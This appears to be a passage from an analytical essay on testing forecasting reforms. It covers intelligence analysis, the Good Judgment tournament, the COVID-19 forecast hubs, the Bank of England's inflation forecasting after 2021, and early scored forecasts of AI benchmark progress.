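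History supports the claim that reforms decay. The agencies abolished their formal warning staff in 2011, and several of Fingar's projects ended soon after he left in 2008. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of a later book by Betts, reports his view that better procedures bring only marginal gains because most failures come from policymakers. Iraq fits this view less well, since the mistakes were in the analysts' own estimate.

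But we can learn little about whether reforms work from the fact that some failures are inevitable. A perfectly calibrated agency that makes 200 judgments at 95 percent confidence will still be wrong about ten times. A useful reform might cut failures from 20 to 10, and the public would still see ten failures. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures remain inevitable. The paradox disappears once we also count false signals, because similar signals appear in many cases where nothing happens.

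### Judging a reform without a record from before it

Nobody can say how much the reforms changed the accuracy of American intelligence, because there is no scored record from before 2007. Tucker's example of Iran and Marchio's list of later surprises, such as the Arab Spring in 2011 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, can't settle the question, because these cases were chosen for how they turned out. The lack of a record doesn't show that the reforms failed, either. Tests so far give weak support for the analysis of competing hypotheses and somewhat better support for the analytic standards, though the evidence for the standards comes from trainees.

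An auditor could still reconstruct part of the record. Readers could infer probabilities from declassified estimates written before and after 2007, with the dates removed, and the auditor could compare each period's estimates with a baseline. The test would be rough because the questions changed and agencies choose what to declassify. A better test would use the agencies' uneven adoption of the reforms to compare agencies that faced the same world events with different training. Fingar writes that smaller agencies generally welcomed the joint course, while resistance in one of the largest was almost insurmountable. But outsiders can't make this comparison, because Fingar's office combined all the agencies' ratings in its reports to Congress to avoid embarrassing anyone.

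The surest way to test a technique is to assign analysts to it at random, as Mandel and colleagues' experiment did, and score real forecasts. Brier scores in the Dutch results varied so much that detecting an improvement from 0.185 to 0.135 would take about 335 independent forecasts in each group. The course produced 105 usable forecasts in six years. If each trainee instead answered 20 short questions, 34 trainees would give 680 forecasts. One person's answers are not fully independent, so a real test would need more people, but a single year's intake at a large agency could be enough. Forecasting tournaments collect forecasts in this way, and US intelligence agencies began to fund them a few years after the directive.

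## Testing reforms: pooling forecasts and scoring them in public

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. In April 2020 COVID-19 modelers began sending weekly forecasts to a shared online collection, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Unlike the 2007 analytic standards, both reforms produced dated numerical forecasts, so auditors can check how much the reforms helped.

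### Training, teams and superforecasters

One of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments inside the contest. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before January 2012. Volunteers could change their answers until a question closed. Everyone who answered enough questions received the same payment, but leader boards displayed the best scores.

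In the first year the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to nine groups. Some volunteers received no training, some were trained to build scenarios and some were trained in probability. Within each of these conditions, people worked alone, alone with a view of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. The control group was the untrained people who worked alone. A further 653 people traded in prediction markets. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Team members exchanged news and criticized one another's reasoning online, but each submitted a separate forecast.

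After the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. The table shows average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, and the table gives half their figures so that always answering 50 percent earns 0.25.

| Group | Forecasts from the question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
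|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone (control) | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Untrained teams | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

A single 45-minute lesson lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8 percent (lower is better), which is a lot for so little effort. Working in a team helped more, especially near the deadline. Superforecasters' scores were about half the control group's at first and about a quarter of the control group's in the last week.

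The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because the researchers did not choose them at random. The top scorers from the first year did not drift back toward the average in the second, as they should have if luck had produced their scores. But they had also moved into teams with other strong forecasters, which could have hidden some of the drift. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of picking good people from the benefit of putting them together. Skill certainly contributed to their success. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers the same two years, found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time and that open-minded people with more political knowledge and higher cognitive ability tended to do better.

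The control group was also easy to beat. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, analyzed yes-or-no questions from all four years and estimated that about 19 percent of them ended in a change from the status quo. A forecaster who always put the chance of change at 19 percent would have scored about 0.15. Nobody knew the rate in advance, but any constant answer between 10 and 30 percent would have scored about 0.17 or better. A month before the outcome, untrained people working alone averaged about 0.21, trained people working alone 0.19, trained teams 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08. On average, people working alone did worse than the constant 19 percent forecast, even after training. Trained teams beat it narrowly, and superforecasters beat it by a wide margin.

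### Bias, information and noise

To find out why some groups forecast better than others, Satopää and colleagues split performance into three parts. Bias is a tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. Information is how much forecasts move with the outcome, and noise is movement unrelated to the outcome.

They illustrate this with a game in which people forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The table adds the Brier score each kind of forecaster would earn over many rounds.

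| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the result of the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Wrongly believes heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Has heard about an unrelated toss and takes it for the first one | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

The best and worst forecasters in the table both say 0 percent half the time and 50 percent the other half. We can tell which one's forecasts contain information and which one's are noise only by comparing them with the outcomes.

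The researchers' model applies the same idea to real questions. It assumes that a hidden total of evidence for and against an event determines whether it happens. Forecasters pick up both relevant and irrelevant evidence and can't tell which is which. The model estimates a group's average bias, information and noise from its forecasts on many questions. To explain why one group beat another, the researchers replaced the weaker group's values with the stronger group's one at a time and recalculated the Brier score after each change. The order matters because extra information helps little when noise is heavy, so they averaged the results over all six possible orders.

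The next table gives their estimates for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. Each figure is the percentage by which the change reduced the weaker group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Training teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
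| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained people working alone | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every gain, which the project's designers had not expected. They had meant the training to correct biases and hoped that teams would pool information and resist groupthink. They had also credited superforecasters with spotting clues that others missed, but steadier judgment seems to have mattered more. Satopää and colleagues estimated that removing all noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about half.

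### Why less noise may not help a whole field

These results come from individual forecasts, but a field's consensus is an average of many. Suppose that each forecaster's squared error averages 100, of which 30 is shared error and 70 is noise that differs from person to person. If training halves the noise, each person's squared error falls by 35 percent, to 65. But averaging 50 such forecasters already removes most of the noise, so the training lowers the squared error of their average only from 31.4 to 30.7, or about 2 percent. This kind of training would help an analyst working alone much more than it would have helped the economists' consensus in 2008.

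The model's definition of noise also differs from the usual one because it includes any movement unrelated to the outcome, even if all forecasters move together. If a false rumor convinced every member of a team that a government was about to fall, the model would treat their error as noise, but averaging their forecasts would not remove it. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may agree because they share information or because they share a misconception, but their model allows for such agreement without separating the two causes.

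The tournament's questions were also unlikely to reveal much shared error. IARPA chose unrelated subjects, from bond yields to Ebola to Arctic sea ice, and the model assumes that the outcomes are independent. That is sensible for comparing forecasters, but a field's worst failures happen when many forecasts are wrong at once. Satopää and colleagues name economic forecasting as an area where outcomes may not be independent. They also warn that reducing noise too aggressively could make forecasters interpret evidence too uniformly.

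A second paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), applies the model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging works almost entirely by removing noise, while prediction markets and some statistical methods also reduce bias and make better use of what different people know. Suppose two analysts both start at 50 percent, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if a coup is coming as if one isn't. Each will forecast 75 percent, so their average is also 75 percent, but someone who had seen both pieces would forecast 90 percent. Raising the average would be a mistake if both analysts had read the same report, so anyone who raises it needs to know what information the forecasters share.

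Scoring people in public can also distort their forecasts. In the last ten days before a deadline, superforecasters underestimated the chance of change and were more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to top the rankings. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5 percent but says 0.5 percent will get a slightly better score 95 percent of the time, and a much worse one otherwise. The average score gets worse (0.0495 instead of 0.0475), but the gamble makes first place more likely. Tournament organizers could reduce the temptation by rewarding everyone who beats a set standard instead of only the top few.

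### How a forecast hub works

Forecast hubs apply pooling to statistical models of disease. Research teams choose their own methods, but they all forecast the same quantities in the same format. Europe's hub, which began in March 2021, repeated these steps every week:

1. By Sunday, the latest weekly counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths were complete.
2. Teams had two days to submit forecasts for up to 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. Most gave 23 numbers for each forecast to show their uncertainty. One of these, for instance, was a number that the count had a 97.5 percent chance of staying below.
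3. Software checked the submissions for errors such as negative counts.
4. The organizers combined the submissions into an ensemble by averaging the teams' figures separately for each of the 23 numbers.
5. They published everything, and scored each forecast once the outcome was known.

The US hub combined its forecasts on Tuesdays, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed them and posted them on Thursdays.

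At first the European hub used the mean of the teams' figures. It switched to the median, the middle figure, in July 2021 because a few extreme submissions were making the ensemble's ranges very wide. If five teams put the upper limit for weekly deaths at 1,200, 1,300, 1,400, 1,500 and 20,000, the mean is 5,080 and the median is 1,400.

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues tested both methods on a year of forecasts in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. Their score rewards narrow ranges and penalizes outcomes that fall outside them. They divided each score by that of a baseline forecast, which repeated the last week's figure for the next few weeks with wide ranges around it. A ratio below 1 means the forecast beat the baseline.

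| Forecast | Mean of the models | Median of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, one week ahead | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Cases, four weeks ahead | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Deaths, one week ahead | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, four weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Using the median forecast protects an ensemble from a few bad models, but not when most models are wrong in the same direction, because the middle forecast is then wrong too. Giving more weight to models with better records improved the mean ensemble's forecasts of deaths but did little for the median ensemble's.

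### How well the ensemble did

Sherratt and colleagues scored each model separately for each country, for cases and for deaths, and for each number of weeks ahead. The ensemble beat 91 percent of these scores for deaths and 83 percent for cases. Lower scores are better, and the ensemble's typical score was 0.71, compared with 1.04 for the individual models and 1 for a baseline that assumes nothing will change. A government that relied on one model would therefore have done better with the baseline more than half the time, and it would also have had to guess which model to trust.

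The ensemble was much better at forecasting deaths than cases beyond the next week or two. Its score for cases worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, while its score for deaths worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76. People who die of COVID-19 usually caught it weeks earlier, so recent case counts help modelers forecast deaths. The standard data include no comparable early signal for cases. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so the number of cases four weeks ahead depends on how people behave in the meantime.

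Pooling has had similar success with other diseases, though not in every case. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* reports that ensembles usually match or beat their members, but that a simple historical average of West Nile virus cases in the United States outperformed both the ensemble and most of the models. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which registered its evaluation plan in advance, found that the ensemble did not clearly outperform the single models. Ten weeks of forecasts from 13 teams may have been too few to show a modest advantage.

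### When all the models missed the turn

The US evaluation is less encouraging. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. The ensemble beat the baseline for individual states, but only seven of 22 models did. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasters' 95 percent ranges. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week.

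The teams generally forecast too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking, so the ensemble did too. One likely reason is that all but three of the 26 models in the evaluation assumed that social distancing and other behavior would not change during the forecast period. The baseline also assumed no change, but it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling quickly because its ranges were wider.

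The method of combining the ranges added to the overconfidence. Suppose one model gives a range of 900 to 1,100 cases and another gives 1,400 to 1,600. A hub that averages the lower limits and the upper limits separately will publish a range of 1,150 to 1,350. This is as narrow as either model's range, so readers can't see that the two ranges don't overlap. Allowing for either model to be right would give a range of roughly 900 to 1,600.

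Some of the failure came from a common shock, since nobody could have known in summer 2021 that the Omicron variant would appear. But the ranges had already been too narrow in two earlier waves, and a 95 percent range should have allowed for an event like a new variant. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a similar miss in March 2021, when the Alpha variant made cases rebound and ensembles that had done very well predicted the rebound poorly.

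Better data might have helped forecasters account for variants. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports that a model using the share of infections caused by each variant consistently beat the CDC's ensemble, especially three and four weeks ahead. Adding more teams with the old data would not have supplied this information. The model's designers already knew how much variants had mattered, so the result needs confirming with forecasts made before the outcomes are known.

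### Withdrawing the forecasts

In September 2021 Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who led the US hub, explained why they had stopped including longer-range case forecasts in the official ensemble. They had started with forecasts of up to four weeks, partly because of their experience with influenza. On September 6 they cut the limit for case forecasts to two weeks, and by September 27 they published case forecasts for only the next week. They also limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days. They kept publishing forecasts of deaths for up to four weeks, because the 95 percent ranges had contained the outcome 88 percent of the time even four weeks ahead.

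Because cases in all the states tend to rise together, the leaders looked for long runs of misses in different waves rather than judging a forecast by a single bad week. They settled on an informal rule that a published forecast should never have more than three consecutive weeks in which its 95 percent ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The rule is a weak test because they chose it after looking at the results, but it was a reasonable safety standard, since the threshold was lenient and nearly all the forecasts they withdrew had broken it.

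The shorter limit did not solve the problem. In the last case forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95 percent range in most places, even one week ahead. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts as Omicron was spreading, when the public most needed to know what was coming. But a range that is usually wrong can do more harm than no forecast, because hospitals may plan around it.

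Reich and colleagues could instead have widened the ranges to match past errors. They were starting to study this, but feared that honest ranges might be too wide to be useful. People would at least have learned from such ranges how little anyone knew. The hub kept collecting the longer forecasts for research without publicizing them, so the withdrawal did not erase the record of their accuracy.

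### Projecting several futures

Some modelers dealt with uncertainty about behavior by making conditional projections. The US Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked several teams to project the epidemic months ahead under the same sets of assumptions, such as how many people would get vaccinated. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a paper on England's pooled projections, reports that the evaluation of the US hub covered February 2021 to November 2022 and assessed how plausible the scenarios were and how well calibrated the models were.

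In that evaluation, published in 2023, Howerton and colleagues found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant made their assumptions obsolete. While the assumptions held, the ensemble was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. The ensemble preserved the disagreement among the models instead of averaging it out. The comparison with the forecast hub is not exact, because evaluators excuse a projection's errors when its assumptions fail, even though hospital managers still have to cope with the variant.

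### What the archives can still test

The IARPA tournament ended in 2015. The U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped producing ensemble forecasts of cases in February 2023 and of deaths in March 2023, and stopped accepting submissions in May 2024. But the tournament and both forecast hubs left public archives, so researchers can still test methods that the organizers did not use.

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the European archive to build thousands of smaller ensembles for five countries. Adding models made the ensembles more accurate and more consistent, but most of the improvement came by the third or fourth model, as the averaging formula predicts. Choosing the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks did not consistently improve the ensembles, probably because a model that does well in one phase of an epidemic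 often does badly in the next.

More surprisingly, mixing different kinds of models did not clearly help. Becker and colleagues compared ensembles made up of one type, such as purely statistical models, with ensembles that combined types, and found similar accuracy. They had few single-type ensembles to compare, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The types may also differ less than their names suggest, since a statistical model and a simulation can both rely on last week's case counts and assume that people will keep behaving as they do now. Becker and colleagues suggest that future studies compare how similar the models' errors are from week to week. That would measure shared error directly and show which new models would add something to an ensemble.

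## Testing reforms: economics and the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

In 2008 economists already had archives of dated forecasts, which survey firms and central banks had collected for decades. Their reforms after the financial crisis mostly changed which dangers they looked for. Researchers built models in which borrowers default and banks run short of capital. The US Congress required yearly stress tests of the largest banks in 2010, and the Bank of England began its own in 2014. In 2009 the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, started an early-warning exercise to identify unlikely but very damaging events. From 2011 IMF staff also wrote spillover reports on how policies in the largest economies affect other countries.

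These reforms are hard to score. A stress test projects how much capital a bank would have left after a given slump, but it does not forecast the slump. The IMF presents the findings of its early-warning exercise to ministers and central bankers in private, so outsiders can't compare them with what happened. An auditor can at least check whether the stress tests covered the dangers that later arose. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario assumed very low interest rates, but rates rose sharply. Higher rates cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, and the bank, which the tests did not yet cover, failed in March 2023.

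The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, the next big forecasting failure after 2008, tested whether economists had become better at questioning shared assumptions. Most had assumed before 2008 that banks were sound, and before 2021 that inflation would stay close to 2 percent, as it had for a generation. Because the surge did not start in the banks, it provides little evidence about whether adding finance to the models helped.

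### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would peak at 4.0 percent at the end of that year and then return gradually to the 2 percent target. Inflation reached 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. American forecasts were also far too low. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a neural network that estimates the underlying trend of inflation. In the third quarter of 2021 the survey's forecast for the next twelve months was 2.8 percent, but inflation averaged 8.1 percent.

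The Bank of England's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, who had run the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared seven central banks. The table gives the typical error of their one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, in percentage points. It omits the Federal Reserve, which published only one comparable forecast a year.

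| Central bank | 2015–2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 | 7 times |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 | 7 times |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 | 13 times |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 | 7 times |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 | 4 times |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 | 6 times |

The Bank of England was in the middle of the group. The ranking is a poor guide to forecasting skill, because the same events hit some countries harder than others. Natural gas, for example, became much more expensive in Britain and the euro area than in North America.

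Private forecasters of British inflation did no better than the Bank. Their average forecast had a typical error of 4.67 points in the same period, and its errors since 2015 correlated with the Bank's at 0.97. Two forecasts with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.02 independent ones. But in forecasts made in 2020, the Bank overestimated the following year's economic growth and the private forecasters underestimated it.

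Bernanke concluded from central banks' "large and correlated" errors that global shocks had mattered more than anything peculiar to Britain, and that any faults in method were typical of central banks in general. The comparison supports the claim that the Bank of England's forecasts were not unusually bad, but it can't show whether the errors came from a shock or from a fault that all central banks share.

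Other parts of the review identify faults in the Bank's forecasting. Staff built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which Bernanke thought could make them slow to recognize that the economy had changed. Some of their software was out of date, and they often used judgment to cover up problems in the models. He wanted a new set of models with, among other features, better treatments of energy, housing and finance. He also wanted the Bank to stop assuming that the public always expects inflation to return to target.

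### The Bank of England's audit of itself

Bernanke also recommended that staff regularly explain their largest errors, especially those that unexpected energy prices or interest rates could not account for. The result was the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers forecasts made from 2015 to 2025 of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment. Its method is a good model for other fields:

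1. Staff gave the benchmark models only the data that had been available when the Bank made each forecast.
2. They chose which version of the outcome to use, generally the official figure as it stood three years later. This matters a great deal for growth. Since August 2021, the typical error of the Bank's estimates of growth in the current year has been 0.5 points against the first published figures and 1.4 against later ones.
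3. They separated errors in the forecast from errors in its assumptions. The Bank takes future interest rates and energy prices from financial markets, so staff reran the models with the actual figures to see how much of the miss remained.
4. They compared the Bank with three models and with a survey of outside forecasters.

The staff were judging their own institution, but they published the data and code so outsiders can repeat the work. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The next table shows the staff's results for inflation. Each figure is the alternative's typical error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank did better.

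| Alternative | Start of the data used to fit it | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model using only past inflation | 1997 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Statistical model of 20 economic variables | 1997 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model | 1987 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of outside forecasters | Not applicable | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

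Staff concluded that none of these alternatives would have outperformed the Bank over the decade. That is fair for inflation, since the slightly better results for COMPASS come from a version the Bank revised after the surge. It is less fair for unemployment, which the simple model forecast more accurately than the Bank up to a year ahead. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, tested the Bank's inflation forecasts separately and also found that they beat common statistical benchmarks and matched professional forecasters.

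The unemployment result is discouraging because an audit had already identified the error. The Bank's evaluation office reported in 2015 that the Bank tended to forecast too much unemployment, and the Bank continued to do so at every horizon over the next ten years. One cause was a rule that forecasts must assume announced government policy. In February 2021 the Bank therefore assumed that the government's wage subsidies would end on schedule, although most people expected an extension, which came soon afterward.

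### Splitting the 8.2 points

The Bank's staff estimated that energy prices accounted for about 4 points of the 8.2-point miss. Prices of other imports rose more than the staff had expected, which added almost 1 point. Those increases also fed into British shop prices faster and more fully than in the Bank's models, which may have added 2 more. About 1 point remains unexplained.

The staff put both import effects under "global factors", but an auditor should separate them. The rise in import prices was a shock, while the error in predicting how quickly it would reach consumers came from the models. On this split, roughly 5 points of the miss came from shocks and 3 from the models or unknown causes. Even this may favor the Bank, because staff calculated the effect of energy with a model they had improved after the surge, so some of the 4 points attributed to energy could reflect the better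 model.

The errors that followed the peak are harder to excuse. Two-year-ahead forecasts made since August 2021 have been too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Energy prices fell faster after 2022 than the Bank had assumed, so they can't explain these errors. The staff's main explanation is that workers won higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms then raised prices again. In one model, this effect added nearly 1 point to inflation in late 2023. The staff also suspect that wage and price setting may have changed more permanently. These forecasts overlap and all concern the same episode, so they amount to little more than one observation.

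The Bank also erred in the other direction. In August 2022, with gas prices at a record, its main forecast assumed they would stay high. Staff returned to using market prices that November, but gas prices then fell even faster than markets expected, and the long recession the Bank had forecast did not happen.

### A shock or a shared blind spot

The case for a common shock is that forecasters with very different methods missed by similar amounts. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, argued that the Bank of England would have predicted much of the surge if it had known how energy prices would change. Neither the Bank nor traders knew. In 2022–2025, two-year-ahead forecasts from the Bank and from the simple inflation model had the same average error, 3.9 percentage points.

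But the last comparison also supports the opposite case. Two of the three benchmark models were fitted to data that began in 1997, and the third to data that began in 1987. British inflation never went much above 5 percent between 1997 and 2020. None of the data included the 1970s, so the models' failure doesn't show that no model could have predicted the surge. It may only show that people trained on calm decades, and models fitted to them, predict that inflation will stay calm.

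*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) tests whether the 1970s could have served as a guide for forecasting US inflation in 2021. Using data up to December 2020, a simple statistical model fitted to the whole record forecast inflation of about 3.5 percent. The same model fitted only to 1973–1980 came much closer to the actual figure of 6.93 percent, and adding the model's errors from 1978 and 1979 gave a forecast of 6.83 percent. Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s as a guide at the time, because supply chains were under unprecedented strain, commodity prices were rising and interest rates were low.

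Stevanović knew the outcome when choosing the comparison, however, and anyone who always expects a repeat of the 1970s will raise many false alarms. In November 2010 a group of economists and investors warned Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that its bond purchases risked inflation. No surge came for ten years. In February 2021, Americans over 60, who remember the 1970s, expected higher inflation than people under 40 did (4 percent against 3), but they had also expected more in the calm years before. The neural network shows the same pattern. Its designers built it after the surge, and it forecast the rise far better than the professionals did, but as inflation fell its typical error was more than 2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the professionals.

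The strongest evidence of a fault is how little forecasters allowed for error. In January 2021 the Blue Chip panel of business economists expected US inflation of 2.0 percent for the year, and the average of its ten highest forecasts was only 0.8 points above the average of its ten lowest. Consumer prices in 2021 averaged 4.7 percent more than in 2020. Inflation that high had occurred within living memory, so forecasters could have given it some probability without predicting a war.

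Central banks may also share a tendency to forecast that inflation will return to target because returning it there is their job. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) finds that the Korean central bank's forecasts were too high in 2013–2016 and 2019–2020, when inflation was below target, and too low in 2021–2022, when it was above. Errors toward the target in both situations are unlikely to be due to chance alone. In Britain, Taylor says, the committee sometimes adjusted the forecast substantially when it strayed too far from 2 percent, to signal where interest rates might go. An auditor can't tell how much of such a forecast is a prediction and how much is a message to investors.

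Forecasters with independent models can also make the same error if they borrow the same assumptions. Several central banks use the interest rates that markets imply, and Coroneo notes that these have often been poor predictors. In August 2021 markets implied that the Bank of England would raise its rate by 0.45 points, but the Bank raised it by 5.15 points.

On this evidence, economists missed the first rise in inflation mostly because an unforeseeable shock upset all their forecasts, but their confidence that it would soon pass was mostly a shared mistake. The verdict on the 2008 financial crisis was similar, in that economists could not have foreseen its date but were not justified in their faith in banks.

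### Whether economists still copy one another

If forecasters stayed close to the consensus before 2008 to protect their careers, the reforms gave them little reason to stop. A test that Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati proposed in 2006 might show whether forecasters herd in this way, which correlated errors can't. Suppose an economist privately expects 4 percent inflation, sees a consensus of 2 percent and cautiously publishes 3. The outcome will be above 3 more than half the time. The auditor therefore measures how often the outcome was higher still when a forecast was above the consensus, and how often it was lower still when a forecast was below it. If the average of the two shares is well above one half, forecasters are herding.

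A common shock doesn't bias this test. In 2021 the outcome was higher than nearly every forecast, so the first share would be close to 100 percent and the second close to zero, and their average would be about one half. Running the test on one long survey, before and after 2008, would show whether economists now copy one another less, but no one seems to have done this.

### Scenarios in place of a central forecast

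For almost thirty years the Bank of England published fan charts, which surround the central forecast with bands showing how likely other outcomes are. Bernanke thought the charts had weak foundations and drew little public attention. He recommended replacing them with several conditional projections, called scenarios, published alongside the central forecast.

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from economists who follow the Bank. Many asked how its models had been allowed to decay. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the interest rate committee, objected that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, asked how anyone would hold the committee to account for its choice of scenarios. With a fan chart, auditors could check over many years how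 often outcomes fell within the bands. Another economist doubted that presentation mattered at all, because the committee's judgments about the economy would have driven its decisions whatever the format.

In April 2026, after a war in the Middle East had raised energy prices, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had proposed. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month contained three scenarios and designated none as central.

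| Scenario | Energy prices | Further effects on wages and prices | Peak inflation | Inflation at the end of the three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow market prices | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Strong | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

Scenarios help people prepare, as stress tests do, because a reader of the April report could see that 6 percent inflation was possible. They probably do little to reduce shared error, because all three scenarios came from the same staff and models and varied the two things that had gone wrong in 2022. Taylor argued that the Bank still has a central forecast even when it doesn't publish one, because staff build every scenario as a departure from it, so a mistake in it carries over to all of them. He also published the forecast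 that the usual method would have produced in April, which lay between scenarios A and B.

Scenarios without probabilities are also much harder to score. In July the Bank returned to a central forecast, which, according to Scotiabank (2026), put inflation at 3.2 percent at the end of 2026 and 2.1 percent a year later. The committee warned that inflation was more likely to exceed this forecast than to fall short of it. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) recorded inflation of 3.5 percent in September and forecast about 5 percent by the middle of 2027. The July forecast already looks too low, and auditors will soon be able to measure the error.

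No such verdict is possible on the April scenarios, because a peak of 5 percent would fall between B and C and the committee never said how likely either was. An auditor could still rerun the April models with the energy prices that occurred, as the Bank's staff did for 2021. But the audit would have been simpler if the committee had published the chance that inflation would pass 5 percent, the kind of guidance Taylor now suggests adding to scenarios.

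## What the record of AI forecasts shows so far

People have attached probabilities to AI progress for only a few years, and most of their questions have not resolved yet. The small scored record consists of one tournament, several surveys, and a few sets of predictions that their writers graded themselves.

Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected some of the earliest AI forecasts, which covered scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to test AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. Superforecasters working through the firm Hypermind made the largest errors. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting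 website, were the best calibrated.

### Four surprises with one cause

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

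| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, if they were independent | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |

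The last row is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, because the four results were not independent. Better language models raised all the scores at once, so anyone who underestimated the pace of progress was bound to underestimate all four.

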